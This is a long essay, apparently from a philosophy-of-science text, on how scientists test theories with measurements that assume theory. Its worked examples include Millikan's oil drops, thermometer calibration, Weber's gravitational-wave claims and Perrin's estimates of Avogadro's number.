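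Radiocarbon dating is a simple example. Living things take in a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in an old piece of wood shows how old it is. Scientists first have to know how much the wood originally contained, which they learn from objects historians have already dated. They can then use radiocarbon to check the historians' dates, so the two kinds of date support each other.

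Isaac Newton's argument about the moon has the same structure. In one minute, the moon falls about 15.1 Paris feet (an old French unit) towards the earth from the straight line it would otherwise follow. It is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as we are. If the force on it varies inversely with the square of the distance, the force is 60² times as strong at the earth's surface, and a body there would fall 60² × 15.1 feet in a minute. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so in one second, a sixtieth of a minute, it would fall

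60² × 15.1 / 60² = 15.1 feet.

Pendulum experiments showed that bodies near the ground fall about this far in a second. Newton concluded that the force on the moon is ordinary gravity.

Norton points out that the argument also works in reverse. If we assume that the force on the moon is ordinary gravity, the two measured falls imply that gravity varies inversely with the square of the distance. Each claim is a premise in the argument for the other. By itself, this would be no better than Dalton's reasoning about HO. But Newton had already found that the forces on the planets and on Jupiter's moons follow an inverse-square law, so he had independent evidence for one of the two claims.

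Scientists starting on a new subject often have to assume something for which they have no evidence yet. Norton compares this kind of assumption to the wooden frame that holds up the stones of an arch until the builders finish it. Scientists who use such a hypothesis have to find independent evidence for it later. Dalton had assumed that atoms combine in the simplest possible ratios, and chemists dropped this assumption when they could not find such evidence.

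Norton also answers the worry about equally coherent rivals. He thinks competition between theories is unstable, because when one theory gains a small advantage, its new facts can support further inferences. Thomson's opponent Philipp Lenard held that cathode rays were waves in the aether. Waves bend when their speed varies from place to place, so a uniform magnetic field should not have bent them, but it did. Lenard could only suggest that the field had somehow disturbed the aether. The rays also delivered negative charge to a metal vessel, and this became harder to dismiss as an accident of the apparatus once Thomson was ahead.

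This is a plausible account of how physicists came to agree, but a false theory that happened to be ahead could gain from the same process. Norton relies on further evidence to prevent this. He treats observation and experience as the foundation of the whole structure, so he avoids BonJour's problem of explaining how a system of beliefs gets input from the world. But he must still explain how observations that assume a theory can test it.

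He thinks the web is harder to adjust than Quine supposed, because the beliefs in a mature science are rigidly connected. If someone discovered a mineral that was not made of atoms, it would upset the whole of chemistry and the quantum theory behind it, so chemists could not make room for it with a few small changes.

### When two instruments agree

A calculation shows how much mutual support can be worth. Suppose that a quantity has 100 possible values, all equally likely beforehand. An instrument shows the right value with probability p, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to show any of the other 99. Two independent instruments of this kind show the same value. The probability that both are right is p². The probability that both show the same wrong value is (1 − p)²/99, because the second has to match the first by luck. So

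P(right | they agree) = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²/99].

If two instruments are each right 30% of the time, the probability that both are right when they agree is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.00495), or about 95%. It is this high because, although each is usually wrong, they are very unlikely to make the same mistake. C. I. Lewis made this kind of argument in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story.

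If each instrument is right only 1% of the time, it does no better than someone who picks a value at random. The formula then gives 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0099), which is still 1%, and adding more such instruments that agree would not change the result. Coherence can increase the credibility of reports only if they already have some, but even a little is enough. If each instrument is right 5% of the time, agreement between two raises the probability to about 22%, and agreement among three raises it to about 59%.

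The instruments' independence also matters. If the second simply copies the first, they are bound to agree, and the probability that the value is right stays at 30%. Even a one-in-ten chance that the second copies the first lowers the probability that a value they agree on is right from 95% to about 60%.

BonJour thought that C. I. Lewis had conceded too much. He claimed that if enough independent witnesses agree, they can justify a belief even if none of them has any credibility alone. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, showed that this is false on the usual definitions. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the reports of two witnesses that A is true. If neither report has any credibility alone, then P(A | E₁) = P(A), which means that the first witness is just as likely to report A when it is false as when it is true. The same goes for the second. If the witnesses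 do not influence each other, then

P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | ¬A) P(E₂ | ¬A) = P(E₁, E₂ | ¬A).

The pair of reports is therefore just as likely whether A is true or false, so it leaves the probability of A unchanged.

Huemer later rejected these definitions and proposed, among other things, that a report has no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness fails to agree. With this definition, agreement between two such witnesses can raise the probability of A. But if a report raises the probability of A when the other witness agrees and leaves it unchanged otherwise, then hearing that report alone already makes A somewhat more likely, since the other witness may turn out to agree. So agreement seems to amplify a little existing credibility rather than create it from nothing.

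Ted Poston argues that the proof shows only a limitation of probability theory and does not apply to theories like Thagard's, in which coherence depends on explanation. That may be so, but Thagard already gives observations some credibility of their own.

### Whether more coherence means more truth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even when the reports are independent and each has some credibility. Both proofs assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say, not on how reliable the witnesses are, and that the witnesses' reliability is equal across the two sets.

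Bovens and Hartmann's proof compares sets of three claims, each reported by a different witness. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities, before any reports, that none, one, two or all three of the claims are false. Suppose that a witness is x times as likely to report a claim if it is false as if it is true. After the reports, the probability that all three claims are true is

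a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None false, before the reports | 10% | 10% |
| One false | 20% | 30% |
| Two false | 70% | 0% |
| All three false | 0% | 60% |
| All true, after reports from good witnesses (x = 0.1) | 79% | 77% |
| All true, after reports from poor witnesses (x = 0.5) | 27% | 31% |

The first set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are good, and the second when they are poor. A measure that ignores the witnesses has to rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one case, and in both if it ranks the sets equally.

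Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who report exactly the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that two claims are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. Two instruments that agree on one of 100 equally likely values score 100, and two that agree on one of two values score 2. Suppose each instrument either works perfectly or picks a value at random. If each has a 30% chance of working, the probability that the agreed value is right is 95% when there are 100 possible values and 78% when there are two. If each has only a 5% chance of working, the probabilities are 28% and 55%, so the agreement with the higher coherence score is now less likely to be right.

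Another measure divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It avoids Olsson's result, but only because it gives every case of complete agreement the same score, 1.

One can object that comparing 100 values with two is unfair, since a claim with one rival starts out much more probable than a claim with 99. Olsson lets the starting probabilities vary, but Bovens and Hartmann hold them equal, which is why both of my sets start at 10%. Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs, among others, have questioned what else the comparison should hold equal. But the more it holds equal, the closer defenders come to making coherence a guide to truth by definition. Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. Olsson replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this would give up one of the clearest intuitions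 behind coherentism.

Other philosophers accept the results but think that coherence is still useful. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. A lack of coherence is also often a good reason to look for a mistake.

Norton rejects the whole approach because he does not think coherence is a matter of probability. Copernicus's astronomy was more coherent than Ptolemy's because many of the circles Ptolemy had introduced separately for each planet turned out to reflect the earth's motion. Astronomers found this impressive without calculating any probabilities. Norton also doubts that there is always a definite probability that a witness would report A if A were false, since A might be false in many ways. This is a serious problem if A is the claim that electrons exist, but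 a much smaller one if the witness is an instrument with a known rate of error.

The results show that scientists cannot tell how much an agreement is worth from the content of the reports alone, though they may still be right to value agreement. In the example with three claims, someone who knows how reliable the witnesses are can work out which set is more likely to be true without a measure of coherence.

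## Whether measurements that assume theory can test theory

When two instruments agree, scientists need to know how reliable each one is to judge how much the agreement means, and they usually rely on theory to find out. Philosophers call this dependence "theory-ladenness", and Thomson's value for m/e is a clear example. If every measurement is theory-laden, it may seem that scientists can test a theory only against other theories, or even only against itself.

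### Seeing, describing and inferring

Norwood Russell Hanson, who introduced the phrase "theory-laden" in 1958, was writing about sight. Tycho Brahe thought the sun moves round the earth, and Kepler thought the earth moves round the sun. Hanson argued that in one sense they would not see the same thing at dawn. Thomas Kuhn supported a similar claim with an experiment in which two psychologists briefly showed people playing cards. When the card was a black four of hearts, people reported an ordinary one, such as a red four of hearts. They described it correctly only after seeing it several times.

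Norton (2026) replies in *small-e empiricism* that Hanson confuses two meanings of "see". The same light reaches Tycho's and Kepler's eyes, but they interpret it with different assumptions, and further evidence can show whose assumptions are right.

Expectations and habits can also distort what people report, but scientists have found ways to check for this. Around 1800, the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant who timed the passage of stars 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than he did. Friedrich Bessel later found consistent differences of this kind between other careful observers, and astronomers learned to measure and correct for them. In the 1920s, a laboratory in Vienna reported faint flashes on a screen, apparently from particles that certain elements gave off under bombardment. Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge could not find them. His colleague James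 Chadwick went to Vienna and sometimes arranged the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen, without telling the people counting the flashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way, and both laboratories then rejected the Vienna data.

Paul Feyerabend held that observation reports get their meaning from theories, so that "mass", for example, means different things to a follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein. He thought that if two theories are different enough, their supporters will not share a single observation statement. No experiment could then decide between the theories, because their supporters could not agree on its result.

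In practice, scientists with rival theories can usually describe a result in terms that do not depend on what they disagree about. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier reported the same water levels in a test of gases, though Priestley took the levels to show how much phlogiston a gas contained and Lavoisier how much oxygen. Norton gives an example from physics. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau found that water flowing in the same direction as a beam of light adds only about 44% of its own speed to the light's. Physicists explained this by supposing that the water partly drags the aether along. Einstein's theory of relativity has no aether but implies the same figure. Einstein and an aether theorist might mean different things by "velocity", but both could accept Fizeau's report, which he based on the flow of the water and a shift in a pattern of light and dark bands.

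Even if observers see accurately and agree on what their words mean, they still need assumptions to turn readings into evidence. A doctor cannot learn anything about a fever from the height of a column of mercury without assuming something about how mercury expands. This kind of theory-ladenness is the real threat to testing, because scientists might interpret a reading using the same assumption they are trying to test.

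### When a test is circular

Suppose a student wants to test Ohm's law, which says that the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage across it. She has a voltmeter but nothing that measures current, so she calculates the current by dividing the voltage by the wire's resistance. Her results will fit the law whatever the voltmeter shows, because she used the law to calculate the current.

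A scientist may use the theory she is testing to calculate a result from a reading. She still risks finding evidence against the theory if some of the readings she could have got would have led to a result that conflicts with it. If every reading she could have got would have led to a result that agrees with the theory, the test is worthless.

One way to avoid a worthless test is not to assume T at all. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998), Peter Kosso points out that the theories supporting an observation need not include the one it tests. He thinks this independence can keep the test from being circular. Thomson's measurements met this condition fairly well, since the laws he used for electric and magnetic forces did not imply that cathode rays were particles.

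But independence is not strictly necessary. Suppose the student connects a resistor in line with the wire, so that the same current flows through both, and calculates the current from the voltage across the resistor. She is still assuming Ohm's law, but only for the resistor. If she then replaces the wire with a light bulb filament, she finds that the current is not proportional to the voltage across the filament, because the filament's resistance rises as it heats up. Independence also does not guarantee a correct result, since an independent assumption can still be false.

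The January 2026 revision of the encyclopedia's entry on theory and observation reports that philosophers of science now tend to accept theory-ladenness and even welcome it. Without some theory, nobody could tell what a number in a notebook had to do with the question being studied. The entry also warns that scientists can use theory in ways that settle the result in advance, and that we can tell whether they have only by examining each case closely.

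### How to check the first thermometer

Early work on heat contained a circle like the student's. Suppose someone marks the level of the fluid in a glass tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the space between into 100 equal degrees. If V is the volume of the fluid, and V₀ and V₁₀₀ are its volumes at the two fixed points, the thermometer reads

θ = 100(V − V₀)/(V₁₀₀ − V₀).

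Between the fixed points, this is the true temperature only if the fluid expands evenly, by the same amount for every degree. To check that, she would have to compare the volume with the true temperature. If she takes the temperature from the same thermometer, any fluid will seem to expand evenly, because she calculated θ from the volume.

The choice of fluid makes a large difference to a thermometer's reading. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang's standard philosophical study of the problem, reports that when a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate fluid by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should make a mixture at 50, and mercury came closest to the readings he expected. But his test assumed that water needs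 the same amount of heat for each degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, any two thermometers of that type must agree when placed in the same bath. Regnault called this requirement comparability. It assumes little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time. He found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at around 350°C. Air thermometers still agreed closely when he changed the density of the air inside them, so he chose the air thermometer.

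The air thermometers could have failed this test, so it was not circular. But passing it did not prove them right, since they might all have shared the same error. Regnault had good grounds for rejecting mercury at high temperatures, but weaker ones for believing that air expands evenly.

Scientists got further by what Chang calls epistemic iteration. They start with an unproven standard, use it to develop a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. But the same lukewarm water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other if the first has just been in hot water and the second in cold, and we now trust the thermometer over our hands.

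The same thing happened to the air thermometer. In the middle of the nineteenth century, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin, and no relation of J. J. Thomson) used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular fluid. He and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and used ordinary thermometers to measure how much their temperature changed. From this they could calculate how far an air thermometer departs from Thomson's scale, which is less than a tenth of a degree between the freezing and boiling points of water. They could use imperfect thermometers to find this correction because errors in the thermometers had little effect on it. If the thermometers were wrong by 1%, a correction of 0.05 degrees would be wrong by only 0.0005 degrees.

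Chang contrasts this with iteration in mathematics. Someone who finds a square root by repeatedly improving a guess can check the answer by squaring it. Scientists have no such check on temperature, so they have to judge each new standard by whether it makes their measurements more precise and more consistent with one another. The process is much like rebuilding Neurath's ship, except that Chang describes how the sailors can end up with a better ship than they started with.

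### From a falling drop to an electric charge

Robert Millikan, who began his oil-drop experiments in Chicago in 1909, had to assume much more than Regnault. He sprayed oil between two horizontal metal plates and watched a single drop through a small telescope. With no electric field, the drop fell at a steady speed v₁, because air drag balanced its weight. When he switched on the field, the electric force lifted the drop at a steady speed v₂. These speeds were almost all he observed.

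The inference from speed to charge depends on Stokes's law, which says that the drag on a small sphere of radius a, moving at speed v, is 6πηav. Here η is the viscosity of the air, or how strongly it resists flow. If the oil is denser than the air by D, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then for the falling drop

(4/3)πa³Dg = 6πηav₁, so a = √(9ηv₁/2Dg).

This gives the radius of a drop too small to measure directly. When the drop rises, the electric force on it must balance both its weight and the drag. If its charge is q and the field has strength E,

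qE = 6πηav₁ + 6πηav₂, so q = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂)/E.

A drop with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre falls at about 0.11 millimetres per second. In a field of 3,000 volts per centimetre, each additional electron changes the drop's upward speed by roughly 0.14 millimetres per second, a difference that is easy to measure with a stopwatch.

Drops often gained or lost charge while Millikan was watching them. The radius, the viscosity and the field stayed the same, so they cancel when we compare two charges on one drop:

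q/q′ = (v₁ + v₂)/(v₁ + v₂′).

Millikan found that these ratios were ratios of whole numbers, as they should be if charge comes in equal units. To reach this result he had to assume that the drag on a given drop is proportional to its speed, but he did not need to know the viscosity of air or the drop's size.

He needed those to find the size of the unit, and here he had a further problem. The drops were so small compared with the gaps between air molecules that they fell faster than Stokes's law implies, and the smallest drops seemed to have the largest unit of charge. Millikan corrected the law by assuming that the unit is really the same for every drop. Let e₁ be the unit calculated without a correction, e the true unit, l the average distance that a molecule travels between collisions, and A a constant. His correction implies that

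e₁^(2/3) = e^(2/3)(1 + Al/a).

Plotting e₁^(2/3) against l/a for drops of many sizes should therefore give points on a straight line, and the points did lie close to one. He could find e from where the line met the axis.

To measure the charge of the electron, Millikan assumed that all electrons have the same charge. His measurement could still test that assumption, because the points would have been scattered if electrons had different charges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward makes the same point about the whole experiment. Millikan's assumptions about electrons influenced what he measured and how he described it, but he could still have found that charge has no smallest unit, or that the unit has no single value.

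### The drops Millikan left out

An experimenter can also guarantee a result by discarding whatever conflicts with it. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, reported charges much smaller than Millikan's unit and thought there might be no smallest charge. In 1913 Millikan published results for 58 drops and said these were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days. In the 1970s the historian Gerald Holton examined the notebooks and found that Millikan had left out many drops, often with a comment beside the figures on how good or bad they looked. Holton concluded that Millikan's belief in a unit of charge had guided his choice of which data to trust.

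Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, went through the same notebooks and came to a milder conclusion. The notebooks record 107 drops from mid-February 1912 onward, when the apparatus was working properly, including the 58 in the paper. Millikan never calculated a charge for many of the others, so he can't have rejected those because the charge was wrong. Franklin calculated that including the omitted drops would hardly have changed the value of e, though it would have made the value look less precise.

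At least one omission is hard to defend. Millikan wrote "Publish" beside the second drop of April 16, 1912. He then calculated the charge, found that it did not fit his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the drop or explained why he left it out.

Even so, selection cannot account for his main result. If charges could have any value, and Millikan kept only drops whose charge was within e/20 of a whole multiple of e, about one drop in ten would pass by luck. He would have needed about 580 drops to find 58 that passed, but he had only 107. His readers could not make this calculation, however, because he had told them that he had left nothing out.

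### A mistake about air

Millikan's value for e was about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, which is 0.6% lower than the value accepted today. Most of the error came from his figure for the viscosity of air, which was about 0.4% too low. In his equations, a drop's radius a is proportional to the square root of the viscosity η, and its charge q is proportional to ηa, so q is proportional to η^(3/2). An error of 0.4% in the viscosity therefore causes an error of 0.6% in the charge. He could not have discovered the error by timing more drops, because it affected them all in the same way.

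Physicists discovered it through X-rays. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on their wavelength and on the distance d between neighbouring atoms. To measure wavelengths in this way, physicists first had to calculate d, and for this they used Millikan's charge. Let ρ be the density of rock salt, M the mass of one mole of it, and N the number of molecules in a mole, which Jean Perrin had also estimated. A cube of side d contains half a molecule on average, so its mass is M/2N. N is equal to F/e, where F is the charge on a mole of electrons, a quantity that chemists can measure by electrolysis. Putting these together gives

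e = 2ρFd³/M.

In the 1920s physicists learned to measure X-ray wavelengths without assuming a value for e, by using a ruled grating, a surface with many fine lines at a known spacing. The wavelengths came out about 0.2% longer than those they had measured with crystals. This meant that d was about 0.2% larger than they had thought and, since e is proportional to d³, that e was about 0.6% larger.

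As Duhem would have expected, the conflict did not show which assumption was false. Some physicists suspected the gratings, and others suspected flaws in the crystals. In 1932 the Japanese physicist Kunio Shiba suggested that Millikan had used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. New measurements over the next few years supported him, and when physicists recalculated Millikan's result with the new figure, it agreed much better with the X-ray value.

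Theory-ladenness did harm here, since a false assumption about viscosity gave physicists the wrong value of e for about twenty years. But relying on the assumption did not prevent them from correcting it. The error also didn't affect the evidence that charge comes in equal units, because the viscosity cancels out of the ratios between charges.

### When nobody knows what the right result is

Physicists could check the viscosity of air by measuring it again. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought that checking is much harder when scientists are looking for something that may not exist. In *Changing Order* (1985), he discussed Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, they needed to know which detectors were good.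 But a good detector detects gravitational waves if there are any to detect, so they first needed to know whether there were any. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that the experiments alone could not settle the question, and that physicists settled it through negotiation and the influence of prominent critics.

Franklin replied that experimenters can test a detector with a signal they already understand. Weber's critics fed short pulses of energy into their cylinders, and their detectors registered them. Their method of analysing the data also picked out these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his method might detect better. The critics then analysed their data with his method as well and still found no waves. They also distrusted him because one of his computer programs contained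 an error and because he had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors when the recordings had been made about four hours apart.

Collins answered that calibration works only if the artificial signal is enough like the real one, which is a further assumption. This is true, but physicists can give reasons for or against that assumption, as both sides did. Collins has shown that no rule could have forced Weber to give up, but not that Weber's critics lacked good evidence.

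The physicists who detected gravitational waves in 2015 also relied on the theory they were testing. They used Einstein's theory of gravity to work out the masses of two merging black holes from the shape of the signal, although nobody had thoroughly tested the theory for gravity that strong. A good fit between the signal and the theory was therefore not enough to test the theory. According to Jamee Elder's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicists also looked for signs of error. They subtracted the predicted signal from the data and checked that the remainder looked like noise. They also estimated the masses separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal. If the theory were badly wrong about black holes, either check could have failed, although passing both does not rule out every error.

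### Winding back

Norton thinks philosophers worry about theory-ladenness because they have the wrong idea of experience. Many empiricists have tried to separate sensations strictly from everything people infer from them, which lets critics object that no report is free of theory. Norton proposes treating experience as a physical process that starts at the object and reaches us through a series of stages. Light leaves a star, passes through a telescope and darkens a spot on a photographic plate, and an astronomer measures the spot. She then reasons back from the spot to the star. Some stages are nearer the star and others nearer the astronomer, but there is no stage at which experience ends and theory begins.

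He calls this view small-e empiricism. It keeps the old empiricist claim that we can learn facts about the world only from experience, but rejects what he calls Big-E Empiricism, the idea that experience tells us only about experience itself.

If someone disputes a report, scientists can "wind back" to a stage nearer to themselves, which they can describe without the disputed assumption. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that distant galaxies are moving away from us at about 500 kilometres per second for every megaparsec (3.26 million light years) of distance. He had worked out the distances to nearby galaxies from stars that brighten and dim regularly. The period of this cycle shows how bright such a star really is, and comparing this with how bright it looks gives its distance. In the 1940s and 1950s, Walter Baade showed that there are two kinds of these stars, and that the ones Hubble had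 relied on were about four times as bright as he had assumed. A star four times as bright looks the same from twice as far away, so the distances doubled and Hubble's figure halved. Astronomers could still use the measured periods and apparent brightness, so they replaced the false assumption and calculated again. After further corrections, the figure is now about 70.

When an assumption behind a measurement turns out to be wrong, scientists can correct the result only if they have kept the right records. In the 1920s, Albert Michelson measured the speed of light by timing it between two mountains in California. Surveyors had measured the distance to within about two centimetres. It later emerged that an earthquake might have changed the distance by several feet before he made his measurements, and nobody had measured it again in time. Physicists could tell his result was doubtful, but they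 could not correct it.

Winding back also works only if someone thinks of the assumption that needs replacing. In 1934 Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced a radioactive substance that did not behave like uranium or any of the slightly lighter elements he checked. Because he assumed that a neutron could change the atomic number of a nucleus by only one or two, he concluded that the substance might be a new element heavier than uranium. Leading chemists worked on his supposed new elements for years before anyone established that uranium nuclei had been splitting into much lighter ones. Fermi had published his reasoning, so it was then easy to see which step was wrong, but until then nearly everyone had thought that step was safe. This is another case of van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot, which winding back does not solve.

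Norton's proposal is nevertheless a good answer to Feyerabend. Scientists can decide between two theories using a description that assumes some theory, as long as it is free of the assumptions on which the two differ. They can usually find such a description a stage or two back.

### What a constructive empiricist could accept

Van Fraassen could agree with most of this, since he already allows scientists to use a theory in their experiments without believing all of it. A constructive empiricist could say that when the X-ray and oil-drop results conflicted, the accepted theories and the accepted value for the viscosity of air did not fit all the instrument readings, and physicists changed that value to make them fit. Van Fraassen could also accept winding back, since scientists can usually wind back to something visible, such as a spot on a plate.

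But van Fraassen would not accept Norton's description of experience. Light waves are unobservable, so anyone who believes they carry information from a star to a telescope already believes in something unobservable. Norton (2026) argues in *small-e empiricism, Briefly* that his opponents have no good explanation of why experience should be a guide to anything, because they treat the processes that connect us with the world as mere tools for prediction. Van Fraassen would probably reply, as he did to Smart, that demands for explanation have to stop somewhere. He has also described empiricism as partly a dissatisfaction with explanations that postulate things no one has experienced. Norton's argument will not persuade someone who shares this attitude, though it gives other people a reason not to adopt it.

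Norton's account is more damaging to the defence of constructive empiricism based on Kusch's point that instruments require more theory than eyesight. Millikan saw an oil drop only as a bright point in a telescope, and he needed optics and a scale to say how far it had fallen. He needed more theory to say what charge it carried, but physicists could test each additional assumption, and they corrected the value for the viscosity of air when it turned out to be wrong. If a constructive empiricist believes Millikan's report of how far the drop fell but not his report of its charge, the reason can't be that only the second report depends on theory.

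## What agreement between independent measurements shows about atoms and electrons

Physicists found the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge because a second measurement, which relied on different assumptions, disagreed with it. Agreement can be informative too, since two methods that go wrong in different ways are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. Philosophers have mostly discussed this argument through the work of the French physicist Jean Perrin, who compared more than a dozen ways of finding Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole. A mole is a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. Perrin's results persuaded many scientists who had doubted that molecules existed.

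### Why physicists doubted atoms

In the kinetic theory of the nineteenth century, a gas consists of moving molecules, and heat is the energy of their motion. The theory explained a good deal, but it gave the wrong figure for the heat needed to warm a gas. If each molecule has n independent ways of moving, and each way takes an equal share of the energy, warming a gas at constant pressure should take (n + 2)/n times as much heat as warming it at constant volume. Hard spheres that only travel from place to place have three ways of moving, which makes the ratio 5/3, or about 1.67, but experimenters found about 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis" (van Fraassen 2008, *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*). Ludwig Boltzmann later got 1.4 by adding two ways of rotating, but he had to assume, without a good reason, that a molecule's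 vibrations take no share of the energy. Quantum theory eventually explained why they don't.

The theory also contained quantities that nobody could measure reliably. Chemists knew how many times heavier one kind of molecule was than another, but they needed N to find the mass of either. Poincaré compared hypotheses about atoms to a poet's metaphors, which do no harm as long as people know what they are worth.

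Van Fraassen argues that the lack of measurements troubled these scientists more than the idea of unobservable things did. Philosophers often quote the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who said in 1836 that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science because it went beyond experiment. They usually leave out his previous sentence, in which he said that what chemists called atoms were really groups of molecules. Later opponents of atoms wanted to base physics on energy instead, but they too postulated things that nobody could observe.

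### Counting grains at different heights

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that microscopic particles in water never stop jiggling. Louis-Georges Gouy showed in 1888 that the motion continued at night in a cellar in the countryside, away from traffic, and did not change when he cut the light a thousandfold. Neighbouring particles moved independently, so currents in the water could not be carrying them. Gouy thought water molecules were knocking the particles about.

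Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, describes how he turned this idea into a measurement. He rubbed a lump of gamboge, a yellow resin used in watercolours, under a trickle of water, which produced a liquid full of tiny round grains. To sort them by size, he spun the liquid in a centrifuge at about 500 times the force of gravity, and the large grains reached the bottom first. He poured off the liquid and spun the sediment again many times, until the remaining grains were nearly equal in size. He measured their density in two ways, getting 1.205 and 1.207 times that of water. He measured their radius in three ways.

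He then put a drop of the liquid in a glass cell a tenth of a millimetre deep. His microscope focused on a layer about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, so he could count the grains at different heights. He expected them to thin out with height, as air does.

The calculation assumes that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule. If so, the grains exert a pressure like that of a gas, nRT/N, where n is the number of grains per unit volume, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Let F be the weight of a grain minus the upward push of the water. The grains settle into a steady arrangement when the difference in pressure between the bottom and top of each thin layer supports the grains in it. If n₀ is the concentration at one height and n the concentration at a distance h above it, this implies

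ln(n₀/n) = NFh/RT.

For gamboge grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), F is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. Perrin found that such grains became about half as common with every 30 micrometres of height. Air has to rise between five and six kilometres to thin out as much. At 20°C, RT is about 2,440 joules per mole, so

N = 2,440 × 0.693/(8 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 3 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 7 × 10²³.

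### Following a single grain

Earlier observers had tried to measure the grains' speed by tracing their paths. The speeds they got implied that a grain had only about 1/100,000 of the energy the kinetic theory required. Perrin explained that a grain changes direction far too often for anyone to follow, so its real path is much longer than the one an observer draws. In 1905 Albert Einstein had avoided this problem by ignoring the path and using only the distance between the grain's starting point and its position some time later.

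His formula follows from the balance in Perrin's cell. By Stokes's law, which Millikan applied to oil drops, a grain of radius a in water of viscosity η sinks at an average speed of F/(6πηa), so nF/(6πηa) grains sink through each unit of area per second. Diffusion, the tendency of grains to spread from crowded places to emptier ones, carries grains back up at a rate of D times the change in concentration per unit of height, or DnNF/RT. In a steady arrangement these rates are equal, so

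D = RT/(6πηaN).

For a grain that wanders at random, the mean square displacement along a line in a time t is 2Dt. Therefore

mean square displacement = RTt/(3πηaN).

Consider a grain with a radius of 0.5 micrometres in water at 20°C, which has a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds. With today's value of N, its mean square displacement in 30 seconds is

(8.314 × 293 × 30)/(3π × 0.001 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 6.022 × 10²³) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres.

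The square root of this is about 5 micrometres, which is easy to measure under a microscope. In two minutes, four times as long, the typical distance only doubles. If water were continuous, N would be infinite and the grain would not move. An online text from eCampusOntario reproduces Perrin's drawings of three grains of almost this size, with their positions marked every 30 seconds.

Einstein said that if his prediction failed, this would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory, according to *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro’s Number*. The prediction seemed to fail at first. The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg thought he had confirmed it, but Perrin calculated that Svedberg's displacements were about seven times too large. Perrin also distrusted them because Svedberg said the grains moved in regular waves. Victor Henri then filmed grains of rubber latex and got displacements nearly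 three times too large. A trace of acid reduced the displacements to about a ninth, although Einstein's formula does not allow for such an effect. French physicists who followed the subject concluded that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption, but they still thought molecules caused the motion.

Perrin asked a student, Chaudesaigues, to repeat the measurement with the carefully sorted gamboge grains. Two series of 50 grains gave values for N of 7.3 and 6.8 × 10²³. Preliminary trials with less uniform grains averaged 8 × 10²³, and grains in sugary water gave 5.6 × 10²³. The plain average of these four results was about 7 × 10²³, the same as Perrin had found by counting grains at different heights.

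### How independent the methods were

Perrin's 1909 paper compares these results with values from other phenomena:

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases, with the volume of the liquid | more than 4.5 |
| Viscosity of gases, with their electrical properties | less than 20 |
| Viscosity of gases, with their exact compressibility | 6 |
| Grains at different heights | 7.05 |
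| Displacement of grains | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Movement of ions in water | 6 to 15 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge of droplets that form on ions | 6 to 9 |
| Charge of ions attached to dust | 6.4 |
| Total charge of alpha particles from radium | 6.2 |
| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 |
| Helium that radium produces | 7.1 |
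| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |
| **Today's value** | **6.022** |

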